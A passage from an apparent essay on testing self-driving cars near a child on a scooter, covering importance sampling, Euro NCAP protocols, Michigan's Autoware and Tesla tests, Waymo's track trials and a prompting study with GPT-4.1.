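Testers can rank cases by criticality, meaning how little room the car has to avoid a collision. Five scooter speeds (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s) and five distances from the car's path at which the child comes into view (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m) give 25 combinations. With a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 7 m/s², a car at 30 km/h can stop before the child reaches its path in eight of them. In two others, the child gets there before the car has begun to brake, so no approach speed would be low enough. In the remaining 15, whether the car can stop in time depends on its approach speed, so these cases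 are the most useful for testing precautionary slowing.

Importance sampling means testing rare, dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs, f(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails case xᵢ and 0 if it passes, p is how often the case occurs on the road, and q is how often the tester runs it. Suppose a child rides out at one van in 1,000, but the tester makes it happen in half of 200 runs. The car fails 20 of these 100 ride-outs and none of the other runs. Each failure counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is one failure per 5,000 vans. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 100,000 runs to see 20 failures.

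The correction depends on p, how often children ride out, which nobody has measured for scooters. If children ride out ten times as often as the tester assumes, the true failure rate is ten times the tester's estimate.

An adversarial search uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next one. If the car stops 2 m short of a child riding at 3 m/s and 1 m short at 3.5 m/s, the program tries 4 m/s, then perhaps a smaller child or a lower sun, until the car fails. The search finds weaknesses efficiently but does not measure how common they are. It can also find failures that depend on behavior no child could produce or on a fault in the simulator. The tester has to keep the search within plausible ranges and repeat the failures on a track where possible.

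An alignment test could search for cases other than collisions, such as the one where the child's satisfaction score is lowest even though the car never touches her, or where the passenger waits longest for a child who isn't crossing.

### Euro NCAP's child behind parked vehicles

Euro NCAP tests automatic emergency braking, which supports a human driver, so its protocols don't cover how a robotaxi should choose its speed. But they are good examples of tests that different laboratories can repeat.

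In the 2026 version, two parked vehicles stand 1 m apart beside the road, with the smaller one nearer to the child's path. The car passes 1 m away from the larger one. A child dummy starts 4 m from the middle of the car's path, reaches 5 km/h within 1 m, and crosses 1 m beyond the smaller vehicle. If the car didn't brake, it would hit the dummy at a point 25, 50 or 75% of the way across the car's width. The laboratory tests each impact point at six car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, by day and by night, which makes 36 combinations. In Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2023), the impact point was always the middle of the car.

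The car may exceed its set speed by at most 1 km/h, the dummy's speed may be off by at most 0.2 km/h, and both must stay within 5 cm of their paths. Even with these strict tolerances, Euro NCAP allows a difference of 2 km/h in the impact speed, because results vary between laboratories and simulations.

The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination and does not have to submit evidence. The laboratory then checks a random selection, normally five combinations by day and five at night.

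The 2023 tests took place in almost empty surroundings. The dummy wore a black shirt and blue trousers, the track was dry, and the car never drove directly into low sun. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that cars could score highly in these conditions and do much worse after small, realistic changes, such as a few traffic cones along the car's path. The 2026 protocol therefore adds "robustness layers", each of which varies one feature of the standard test. Some of the details for the hidden child come from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026).

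| Change to the test | Result the car needs |
|---|---|
| Child 3 km/h faster | Any colour except red |
| Child 2 km/h slower | As good as in the standard test |
| Child starts 3 m away instead of 4 m | Any colour except red |
| Child's path turned by 20° | As good as in the standard test |
| Child emerges between the parked vehicles, or the larger one stands nearer to her path | Any colour except red |

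Each colour stands for a band of impact speeds. For a car that starts at 60 km/h, red means an impact above 30 km/h, so the car can hit the faster child at 30 km/h and still pass that variation. Robustness counts for only 10% of the points for the hidden child. Manufacturers mostly support their claims about altered layouts with data from real driving, but Euro NCAP can ask for a track test.

Even the faster child is slower than the scooter. If the car is 1.8 m wide, the edge of the parked vehicles is 1.9 m from the middle of the car's path. The child covers that distance in 1.4 s at 5 km/h and 0.9 s at 8 km/h, but the scooter would take only 0.6 s. A car could therefore pass every version of this test and still be unable to stop in time for the scooter.

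The laboratory also sets the car's approach speed and holds it until the car intervenes. This is reasonable for testing emergency braking, because the human driver chooses the speed, but the test then covers only reactive braking. To adapt it for a robotaxi, a laboratory would have to let the car drive itself towards the parked vehicles and record the approach speed it chooses as a test result.

Palao and colleagues argue that, for consumer ratings, it matters little whether a poor result comes from the car's perception or its decision-making. Car buyers probably don't need to know, but anyone asking whether the car has the right priorities does need to, because the two faults require different repairs.

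### Pedestrian or cyclist?

Euro NCAP's frontal tests include a child on foot and an adult on a bicycle, but no child on a scooter. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) defines the same two targets. The frontal protocol includes a powered standing scooter as a variation on the adult cyclist. For this variation, the manufacturer submits evidence from real driving instead of a laboratory testing it on a track. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has sections for the method, the dataset and proof that the car classifies objects correctly.

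The law in some places fairly clearly treats a kick scooter's rider as a pedestrian. Germany's traffic regulations don't treat an unpowered scooter as a vehicle and apply the rules for pedestrians to its rider. California's definition of a pedestrian includes people using human-powered devices other than bicycles.

How the car classifies the child matters because it affects where the software expects her to go next. Software may expect a pedestrian to move slowly and be able to stop almost at once, and a cyclist to move faster and keep to the road. A child on a scooter is as small as a child on foot and rides on the pavement, but she moves at about 10 km/h, the speed Euro NCAP uses for a cyclist emerging from behind an obstruction. She also glides with her legs nearly still, unlike most people walking or running. Euro NCAP's researchers tried a pedestrian dummy with "stopped legs" during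 development, which suggests they thought leg movement could affect detection.

A laboratory could put a child dummy on a scooter and move it at the cyclist's speed. The car should have to achieve the same result whether its software classifies the child as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, since a parent won't care about the label. The tester should still record the label, because a car that keeps changing it may also keep changing its prediction of the person's path, as Uber's test car did before it killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018.

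### Which collisions are preventable?

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but it leaves the tester to decide much of what counts as foreseeable and preventable.

The speed measurements above show how hard it is to say what is foreseeable. A developer who relied on those from the Stockholm crossing could argue that the car need not allow for a scooter at 10.8 km/h. But frequency alone seems a poor guide, because anyone who has watched children leave a primary school can foresee a scooter at that speed, however rare it is in the recordings.

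Whether a collision is preventable depends on the car's speed before the child appears. As in the comparison with a reference driver, a tester who takes the car's speed of 30 km/h as given would excuse a collision that the car would have prevented by slowing down beforehand.

It makes more sense to decide how fast a careful driver would pass the van before asking which collisions that driver couldn't avoid. Otherwise the developer could make a difficult case unpreventable by choosing a higher approach speed.

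Cases beyond the boundary are still worth running. No car can avoid a child who suddenly rides out 1 m ahead, but one that hits her at 15 km/h has done much better than one that hits her at 30 km/h. The tester can leave these cases out of the pass rate and report their impact speeds separately.

### When the child stays on the pavement

In every Euro NCAP test with the hidden child, the car hits her unless it brakes, so a car that stopped for every child near a kerb would get full marks. One variation of the adult pedestrian test includes someone who stands still beside the road, but a second pedestrian then walks out just beyond them, so the car has to brake there too.

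Euro NCAP does consider needless braking elsewhere. If a car going at least 40 km/h slows by more than 35 km/h, the manufacturer has to show that the system rarely brakes without cause, and Euro NCAP may run "True Negative" scenarios, in which the car shouldn't brake. The rule appears next to the criteria for head-on crashes between cars, so it isn't clear whether it covers pedestrians. Petersson and colleagues also say that more realistic pedestrian tests will have to distinguish justified braking from false alarms.

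An alignment test needs several versions of this scenario. The car's route, the van and the light stay the same in each, and only the child's behaviour changes.

| Ending | What the car should do | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Child rides into the road | Stop, or hit her as slowly as possible | Late or weak braking |
| Child stops at the kerb | Give her a chance to cross, then go on | Waiting indefinitely |
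| Child continues along the pavement | Pass slowly | Stopping for anyone near a kerb |
| No child behind the van | Pass as slowly as when a child is fully hidden | Slowing only after glimpsing a child |

The tester should run the endings in random order, so that neither the car nor its developer can predict when a child will ride out. The tester should also report the results for each ending separately. If half the runs were ride-outs, a car that stopped at every van and stayed there would pass half the test, and a single average would not distinguish it from a car that failed half the runs with each ending.

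Testers have to set two limits in advance. The first is the highest acceptable speed for passing a van that hides nobody, to check whether the car slows as a precaution. The second is how long the car may wait for a child who is standing still. A passenger might say three seconds and a parent ten, and a child adjusting her helmet may need more than ten.

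## Results from simulation and test tracks

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a two-part study of how an outside tester can judge a self-driving car without access to its software. They tried their method on Autoware.Universe, the open-source software that often waited a long time at a crosswalk. Away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 simulated runs, even though the researchers gave it her exact position.

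### How the Michigan researchers chose their cases

The researchers' Behavioral Competency Test works rather like a driving test for people. It covers 14 skills, such as following another car, turning at a junction and responding to a pedestrian who crosses the road. Part I of the Michigan study explains how they chose the cases for each skill. They calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with recordings of human driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* gives these limits for the pedestrian cases:

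| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Below 0.33 | Among the gentlest 20% |
| Low | 0.33–1.96 | Ordinary braking |
| Medium | 1.96–3.78 | Among the hardest 10% |
| High | 3.78–7.06 | Among the hardest 1% |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 | More than a dry road allows |

The researchers left out trivial and infeasible cases. They ran each remaining case three times because the software may behave differently when a test is repeated. A collision in any run meant the car failed the skill. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 skills.

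They also used several measures to sort the runs without a collision into five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. One measure is the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car reaching the same spot. Less than 1 s counts as aggressive, and 5 s or more as ultra-conservative. When the measures point to different categories, the run goes in the least cautious of them.

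The limits come from traffic research, regulations and the team's judgement. The 5 s limit, for instance, is a default setting in a model for assessing traffic safety. The researchers didn't ask pedestrians or passengers what they wanted, so "ultra-conservative" is a technical label. A parent whose child has just dropped a glove on the crossing might well want the extra seconds.

### At a crosswalk and away from one

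Two of the 14 skills involve a pedestrian. In one she is already using a crosswalk. In the other she walks along the roadside and suddenly starts to cross where there is no crosswalk, which is closer to what a child on a scooter might do.

| | Away from a crosswalk | At a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 33 | 50 |
| Runs | 99 | 150 |
| Collisions | 78 (78.8%) | 0 |
| Car passed before the pedestrian | 15 | 0 |
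| Car let her pass first | 6 | 150 |
| Delay before braking | 1.0–3.1 s | 0.6–1.5 s |
| Speed when braking began | 5.0 m/s | 5.0 m/s |

The car was travelling at 5.0 m/s (18 km/h), almost exactly the highest speed from which it could stop in time for the scooter in the earlier calculation. With the response time and braking assumed there, a car at this speed stops in 3.3 m. In the runs that ended in a collision, the car was at least 6.6 m from the pedestrian's path when she began to cross. Its approach speed was low enough, but it braked too late and too gently, so a tester who checked only its speed past parked vans would have missed the fault.

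The car hit the pedestrian in 21 of the 27 low-risk runs, where ordinary braking would have been enough, and in 33 of the 45 high-risk runs. The collision rate was slightly lower in the high-risk runs only because the car sometimes got past before she reached its path. In three of the 15 runs in which the car went first, she arrived just as it left her path. It gave way in only two of the 33 cases, and in both she stepped out at least 25 m ahead.

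The published response times cover only 38 of the 99 runs. The study doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that in most of the other runs the car hit the pedestrian or passed her without braking.

Perception errors can't explain these results, because the researchers bypassed the software's perception and gave it the true position of everyone on the road. The software may have predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking along the roadside, or it may have been designed to give way mainly at marked crossings. Either would produce the same late braking. The car showed no sign of slowing as a precaution while someone walked beside its lane. When it began to brake, it was still travelling at 5.0 m/s, the same speed as on an empty road.

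The result at the crosswalk is much better, but the 150 runs without a collision are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they covered only 50 cases, each repeated three times.

The time gap was at least 2 s in 140 of the 150 runs (93%), but the share of cautious runs falls to 71% when the researchers also count how far the pedestrian was from the car's path as it drove through. In 37 of the 99 runs in the longest-wait category, the test ended before the car reached the crossing, so the researchers assigned that category without measuring a wait.

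Part of the delay may come from stopping well back. A car that stops 8 m short of the pedestrian's path and pulls away at 1.5 m/s² needs 3.3 s to reach it, even if it sets off the moment she is clear. Passengers might find this slow, but a child would probably prefer it to a car that stops very close to her.

In six runs, the car reached the pedestrian's path less than a second after she had left it. In the closest, she was 1 m away when the car drove through. Its braking was also least adequate in the cases that required the hardest braking. All six runs count as passes, although some would have given a child good reason to be frightened.

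### Braking when there is no need

Autoware.Universe was often too cautious around other vehicles, which the researchers treat as a fault because it slows traffic and raises the risk of rear-end collisions. When a car cut in ahead, the software braked at about 2 m/s² in nearly every run, whether the situation required 0.1 or almost 5 m/s². When following another car, it stayed 5.5 to 9.4 s behind; the study considers 0.9 to 2.2 s normal.

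In a separate test of whole journeys, the car began a left turn on a green light, then stopped in the middle of the junction, blocking the traffic behind it. It was giving way to a vehicle facing a red light on the cross street. The software predicted that this vehicle would drive on because its predictions did not account for traffic lights. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation.

A car's caution in one situation is poor evidence that it will be cautious in another. The same software that made this stop also drove into pedestrians who gave it ample room to brake.

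Average braking can mislead in a similar way. When Autoware.Universe turned right across another vehicle's path, 36 of 111 runs ended in a collision. In those runs, the car braked about as hard as it needed to on average, but it braked too little early on and typically lost 61% of its speed in the last second. Reports on tests near a child should therefore include the whole speed trace.

Neither pedestrian skill includes someone who stays on the pavement, so the Michigan results can't show whether the car would stop needlessly for a child who is only riding past.

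### A crash rate from simulated traffic

The 14 skills cover situations that people anticipated. To find others, the researchers built a Driving Intelligence Test, in which the car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The route includes traffic lights, roundabouts and a stretch of main road.

The simulated drivers make mistakes. At any moment, a driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous lane change or a missed red light. The team adjusted how often this happens until the simulated traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles. Michigan's actual rate, based on crash records from 2016 to 2021, was 3.00.

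At that rate, the tester would learn nothing from most laps. The program therefore finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the tested car and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the other vehicles drive normally. It corrects for this with importance sampling, the method described earlier for the scooter. If the program alters several decisions in one lap, it multiplies their corrections together.

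After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, the estimate for Autoware.Universe was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. The human rate is about a thousand times lower, at 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, or one every 333,000 miles.

The correction removes the bias caused by making dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, but it can't fix an unrealistic traffic model. The researchers checked the simulated crash rate and mix of crash types against real records, but had no comparable records for traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. The comparison with people may also be a little harsh on the car, since a simulator records every bump and drivers don't report all of theirs, but this could hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

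The researchers describe this traffic in terms of vehicles, and every type of crash they report is between vehicles. The rate of one crash every 332 miles therefore doesn't measure how often the car would hit a pedestrian, which is the bigger limitation for judging how it would drive near a child.

The laps revealed faults that had not appeared in the tests of the 14 skills. In a small roundabout, Autoware.Universe could replan its route and get stuck if another car edged in at a particular moment. The Michigan team reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. When it had right of way, the software also tended not to brake for aggressive drivers until they were in its path, which led to several crashes. Similarly, it took the pedestrian into account only once she was in the road.

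These figures should not be applied to commercial robotaxi fleets. Companies such as Waymo use different software, sensors and maps, and the Michigan researchers say that Autoware.Universe may not perform as well as Waymo's system. The tested software also isn't new, since an earlier version of the study, from May 2025, gives the same crash rate. The researchers bypassed perception, so the results don't describe a complete Autoware car, which could do worse if it failed to detect someone.

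### Tests at the point of decision

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) first measured how quickly each car could brake and accelerate. They then tested the cars only from starting positions where a safe course of action existed. Any collision therefore showed a fault in the driving software, and a developer could not claim that it was unavoidable.

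They concentrated on the moment when a car has to choose between waiting and going. Suppose it is approaching a road where other traffic has priority. It can wait if

B(v) ≤ x

where B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from its speed v, and x is its distance from the junction. It can cross ahead of an oncoming vehicle if

u·T ≤ y

where u is the speed limit on the other road, T is the time the car needs to clear the junction, and y is how far away the other vehicle is. It must also have room to stop behind anything standing beyond the junction. The most demanding tests put the other vehicle at or near the smallest distance that still allows the car to cross.

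The same reasoning works for the scooter if the child is in plain view. A car 4.5 m long, travelling at 5 m/s and 4 m from the child's path, can still stop because it needs 3.3 m. To clear a path half a metre wide, its front has to travel 9 m, which takes 1.8 s. A child riding at 3 m/s covers 5.4 m in that time, so the car has to brake if she is closer than this. The tester should therefore place her slightly less and slightly more than 5.4 m away, where a misjudgement is most likely to show.

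This method counts passing the child with a centimetre to spare as safe. Few parents would agree, so an alignment test would need to add a margin that parents accept before calculating the boundary.

Li and colleagues tested four open autopilots, Apollo, Autoware and those built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL. They found collisions, software failures and traffic violations that they say random testing would have had difficulty finding. Most of the accidents happened because the software overestimated what the car could do as the car went from approaching carefully to crossing. Some of the autopilots also drove so cautiously that they could cause congestion.

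Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, applied the method to four systems that use neural networks to turn sensor data more or less directly into driving. All four had safety problems, including accidents and traffic violations. Their top speeds were between 14 and 23 km/h, and the researchers warn that driving so slowly can hide design flaws.

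Each case was run five times because the simulator can produce different sensor data from the same situation. In one case, a system called InterFuser had to join a main road from a standstill with another vehicle 11.3 m from the merging point. The five runs had four different outcomes: a safe wait, a safe merge and two kinds of collision.

InterFuser also crashed occasionally in cases that should have been easier than ones it had passed every time. The Michigan researchers chose their cases to give 95% confidence in a pass, but their calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. InterFuser's crashes conflict with that assumption, and so does one of the Michigan results. In a case with a right-turning vehicle, Autoware.Universe braked and avoided a collision when it started 1.26 and 1.28 s from impact, but didn't brake when it started 1.25 s away.

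It would be reasonable to keep the assumption for planning tests, but not to present the 95% as a measured probability. For the scooter, a tester should repeat the cases near the boundary many more than three times and include some that look easy.

No pedestrians took part in the critical-configuration tests that Li and colleagues describe. The Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark with which they compared their results, does include some. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each incident:

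| Incident | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that finishes its route but hits a child scores 50, while a car that stops for her and stays there, having completed 40% of the route, scores 40. Running two red lights lowers the score slightly more than hitting the child, because it multiplies the score by 0.7 twice, which is 0.49, and hitting the child multiplies it by 0.5. Few of the people in the scooter scene would accept this ranking, so a developer who tuned a car to score well would be optimizing for the wrong behavior.

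Li and colleagues raise another objection, that the score doesn't distinguish collisions the car could have avoided from ones it couldn't. They are right, but a score restricted to avoidable collisions would still need a defensible penalty for hitting a child.

### A child dummy in front of a Tesla

The Michigan team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, software that requires a human driver to supervise it. A child dummy on a low robotic platform crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The researchers attached only a satellite positioning unit to the car and used the car's position to decide when the dummy should move. The Tesla normally drove at 20 mph (32 km/h) on this road.

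The car avoided the dummy in all five cases, which included at least one at each risk level. These results are encouraging but don't establish much, because a car that hits the dummy in 45% of such cases would pass all five about one time in 20. The researchers had limited resources and describe the track tests as a demonstration that their method works with real cars.

We also can't conclude that the Tesla drives better near children than Autoware.Universe. The Tesla's task was harder in one way, because it had to detect the dummy itself, but it faced five cases while Autoware.Universe faced 33. The study doesn't report whether the Tesla slowed before the dummy began to cross, so the result is about reactive braking. The software was also old, since the same test appears in the study's May 2025 version.

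### Waymo's cars slowed before the test had begun

Waymo's track tests came closer to the scooter scene. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put the company's car through Euro NCAP's test with a child dummy behind parked vehicles. They had trouble running the test as planned because the car detected the dummy before it went behind the vehicles, tracked it and slowed down before it came out.

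The car also slowed because, without clear road markings, it sometimes could not determine whether the vehicles beside it were parked or standing in a traffic lane. In some places on the track, it slowed for a junction ahead. The testers deleted a side road and a stop sign from the car's map and covered the signs on the track. They then parked two more vehicles beside the original ones and put objects underneath them so that the car could no longer follow the dummy's movement. With these changes, the car maintained the required speed and avoided the dummy in tests at 10, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h.

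These changes made sense for a test of emergency braking, but they removed the most interesting behaviour for an alignment test. A parent would want to know how much the car slowed when it had detected a child behind the vehicles, and whether it would have slowed if it hadn't. The paper calls the slowing for the junction and for parked cars the system was uncertain about "spurious", but some of it would have protected a child the car had never detected, even if the car didn't slow for that reason.

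Waymo's engineers could tell these reasons apart because they knew what the car had detected and what was on its map. An outside tester would have seen only that the car slowed down.

The paper reports only whether the car touched the target. It doesn't give stopping distances for the child test or the speed the car would have chosen on its own when passing the vehicles. All the authors worked at Waymo, which makes those omissions more important.

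### Should outsiders test these cars on a track?

Schnelle and colleagues conclude that tests designed for driver-assistance systems don't suit driverless cars. Their practical objections are mostly convincing. A driverless car reacts to the whole scene, so a sign or junction not specified in the protocol can change the result. The car may also use what the company has learned about particular streets, such as how often people cross there, which an artificial map of a test track lacks. A company could manipulate the result by preparing a special map. Software updates can make an old result irrelevant.

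The paper also warns that a driverless car could pass the original tests without ever facing the emergency they were meant to create. Publishing that result might give people false confidence. This is a fair criticism of the tests as a measure of emergency braking. But a car that slows early and avoids the emergency has done what most parents would want, so a better protocol would give it credit.

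Waymo prefers its own programme, Collision Avoidance Testing, which it described publicly in 2022. According to Schnelle and colleagues, the programme tests the car's software in thousands of variations of dangerous situations and aims to reflect the frequency and severity of real crashes. It allows far more cases than a track does, including high-speed crashes that would destroy the equipment.

The Michigan researchers argue, in effect, that the public can't check such programmes. They say that companies have released limited information about their tests and that the details of the protocols are often inaccessible. They propose that an independent organisation run the tests and judge the car by its behaviour, without access to its internal workings.

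The Michigan team seems to have the better argument about timing. Schnelle and colleagues suggest that the car's own plans should trigger the dummy, because a tester may otherwise struggle to make it appear at the right moment. That would require the developer's cooperation and could give the car's software a role in its own test. A positioning unit was enough in the Tesla experiment. Timing the dummy this way might be harder with a car that keeps changing its speed on the approach, but the tester could at least record those changes as results.

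Waymo has the stronger argument about how many situations a track can cover. As a sensible compromise, the company could run its large simulations, and an independent tester could choose a random sample to repeat on the track. If the two sets of results differed, the tester would know not to rely on the simulations for similar cases.

### Simulated pedestrians and real children

The Michigan team's simulated pedestrian is half a metre in both width and length, and her starting distance and speed define each case. The descriptions of the two skills don't mention her hesitating, speeding up or turning back. In the runs away from a crosswalk, many real pedestrians would have stopped when they saw that the car wasn't slowing. The 78.8% is therefore better evidence of what the car does when the pedestrian doesn't try to avoid a collision, and is not an estimate of how often the software would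 hit people on a street.

That is useful to know about a car near children, who may not look. But a child can also make matters worse by stopping in the middle of the road because the car has frightened her, or by taking its slowing as an invitation to go. The virtual reality studies described earlier found that how a car approaches affects whether people cross, but tests with a scripted pedestrian can't show this effect.

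Dummies share this limitation and have others. Manufacturers design them to look realistic to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. But the dummies slide along on a platform and have to start from a set position to reach the right speed. In Waymo's tests, this starting position revealed the hidden child dummy. Schnelle and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well such idealised tests represent what happens on real roads.

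A car might react later to a dummy than to a real child because the dummy doesn't move like one, or earlier because it recognises the equipment from previous tests. The Michigan researchers had no access to the Tesla's software, so they couldn't check whether it had classified the dummy as a child, an adult or just an obstacle.

The Michigan team used augmented reality in another track test, a method that could help with testing near a child. A real Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove around Mcity among computer-generated traffic, so it could hit virtual vehicles without damage. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and braked for a virtual car running a red light, but still hit it. The researchers bypassed perception here as well, though they say they could also insert the virtual traffic into the car's camera images.

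A tester could use the same equipment to show the car a virtual child whose movements come from recordings of real children on scooters. This child would move more naturally than a dummy but wouldn't respond to the car. To make her respond, a volunteer could control her from a simulator while watching the car approach. If the volunteers were children, the tester could also see whether they understood what the car was about to do, and ask them afterwards whether it had scared them.

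## Finding out why the car braked or did not

The Michigan tests did not show whether Autoware.Universe braked late for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk because it mispredicted their path or because its designers meant it to give way mainly at marked crossings. Testers can narrow down the cause by changing one feature of the scene, or one input to the software, and checking whether the car's speed changes as it should.

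### Responding to the right reasons

A tester needs a standard to say how the speed "should" change. The most influential one comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which responded to a debate about autonomous weapons and the fear that nobody would be responsible for the harm they caused. The paper gives two conditions for keeping such a system under human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that someone can always trace what the system does back to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

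In the later work at Delft, a reason is a fact that justifies an action, whether or not anyone is thinking of it. The fact that a child beside a van might ride into the road is a reason to slow down. A car tracks this reason if it slows when she might ride into the road and slows less when she can't. A car that slows because it has mistaken the van's shadow for an obstacle doesn't track the reason, even if it slows to the right speed.

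The condition's original wording covers the reasons of designers and deployers, so a robotaxi tuned for quick trips could arguably meet it while ignoring the reasons of the child's mother. Suryana and colleagues include the reasons of people the car affects, such as vulnerable road users, and an alignment test needs this wider version. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked out the condition for cars in which a human and the software share the driving, such as a Tesla on Autopilot. A robotaxi has no driver whose intentions it could follow from moment to moment, so its developer has to anticipate people's reasons.

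### Changing one thing at a time

In the base scene, the child, partly visible beside the van, rolls alone along the pavement towards a marked crossing. The tester runs this scene and then a second version that differs in one respect. The expected changes below are reasoned guesses, which the tester should settle with parents and other stakeholders before the first run.

| Change to the base scene | What the car's speed should do | Why |
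|---|---|---|
| An adult rides the scooter | Stay the same or rise a little | An adult is less likely to ride out without looking |
| The scooter is parked with nobody near it | Rise to the car's normal speed past a van | A scooter can't cross by itself |
| An adult holds the child's hand | Rise somewhat | She is less likely to ride out |
| The crossing has no markings | Stay the same, if she is just as likely to cross | Paint doesn't shorten the stopping distance |
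| The child's jacket is yellow instead of grey | Stay the same | The colour doesn't affect what she will do |
| The van carries a picture of a child | Stay the same | A picture can't ride out |

People will probably disagree most about the unmarked crossing. Fewer people cross where there are no markings, so a car could reasonably predict that the child will stay on the pavement. California law also requires less of drivers there. But few parents would accept a higher speed at an unmarked crossing if the child's movements make it just as clear that she is about to cross.

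The Michigan tests at a crosswalk and away from one differed in more than the markings. The pedestrian was already crossing in the crosswalk test but turned suddenly from the roadside in the other, so we can't attribute the collisions away from the crosswalk to the missing markings.

Speeds also vary from run to run, so a tester needs to repeat both versions and compare averages. An irrelevant change, such as a new jacket, gives a baseline. If the jacket changes the average speed by 1 km/h and an adult's hand changes it by 5 km/h, only about 4 km/h of that 5 is likely to be a response to the hand.

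It is hard to stage two track tests that differ in only one respect. An adult dummy is taller than a child dummy, so the car may detect it sooner over the bonnet of a parked vehicle. Image editing offers more control. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took real driving footage and erased the object cited in a driving model's explanation of its manoeuvre. Five people rated the results of three editing tools, and the researchers chose the one that also removed shadows and reflections, because a red glow on the road would otherwise reveal that a car had been erased.

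### Three explanations for the same speed

Suppose the child has a 1% chance of riding out, and three cars pass the van at 30 km/h. The first doesn't detect her. The second detects her but underestimates the chance by a factor of 20. Both give harm to her 1,000 times the weight of a delay, as her mother would. The third detects her and estimates the chance correctly, but gives harm to her only 50 times the weight of a delay. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 delays, so it doesn't slow.

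A tester with access to the software can correct its inputs one after another:

| What the tester supplies | Car that misses her | Car that underestimates the chance | Car that gives her too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Her true position | 18 km/h | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Her position and the true chance | 18 km/h | 18 km/h | 30 km/h |

The Michigan team took the first of these steps when it bypassed Autoware's perception, leaving misprediction and deliberate design as possible explanations. Autoware's developers could take the next step by overwriting its forecast of where the pedestrian will go. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking may have no separate forecast to overwrite.

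Some cars have more than one fault. A car that both misses the child and underestimates the chance that she will enter the road would slow only after the second correction. A tester who looked only at speeds would then blame prediction alone, so the tester should also check whether the software had detected her before any correction.

An outsider can only change the scene and watch how the car responds. A yellow jacket makes the child easier to detect without making her any likelier to ride out, so if the car slows when she wears yellow but not when she wears grey, it has probably been failing to detect her in grey. This method is less able to show whether the car underestimates the chance that she will ride out or gives too little weight to her safety, because behaviour alone can't fully distinguish a car's beliefs from its priorities, as proved earlier.

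### An experiment with thirteen reasons

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test the tracking condition. They reused the scene from the Delft interviews, in which the car cannot legally overtake a slow cyclist. They gave three of OpenAI's general-purpose models (GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano) a still image from a driving simulator and a description of speeds and distances, then asked whether the car should overtake or stay behind.

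In some runs, the instructions also contained all 13 categories of reasons from the interviews, written as a policy. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the other reasons against each other. The researchers varied whether the model had to reason step by step or compare the two options in separate branches. They ran each configuration 30 times and counted how often the model chose to overtake, their expert reference decision.

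| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, every model stayed behind the cyclist every time. The researchers don't claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions. Adding the text does seem to have caused the change, because the rest of the prompt stayed fixed, but they are right to be cautious about what happened inside the model. GPT-4.1 may have weighed comfort against legality, or it may have treated a long list of considerations as permission to cross the line. The prompt included either all 13 reasons or none, so the results can't show which of them mattered. Removing one reason at a time, or substituting irrelevant text of the same length, would help show why the decisions changed.

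The reference decision is also weakly supported. The study describes overtaking as the choice of a clear majority of experts, but only six of the 18 people interviewed clearly argued for it.

The researchers then put an oncoming vehicle in the scene and kept the reasons in every prompt. They varied the time to collision with that vehicle (1.7 to 8.5 s), the time already spent behind the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 s), whether another vehicle was following, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the model had to keep its explanation short. That makes 120 combinations, or 3,600 runs. They summarised GPT-4.1's decisions with a logistic regression:

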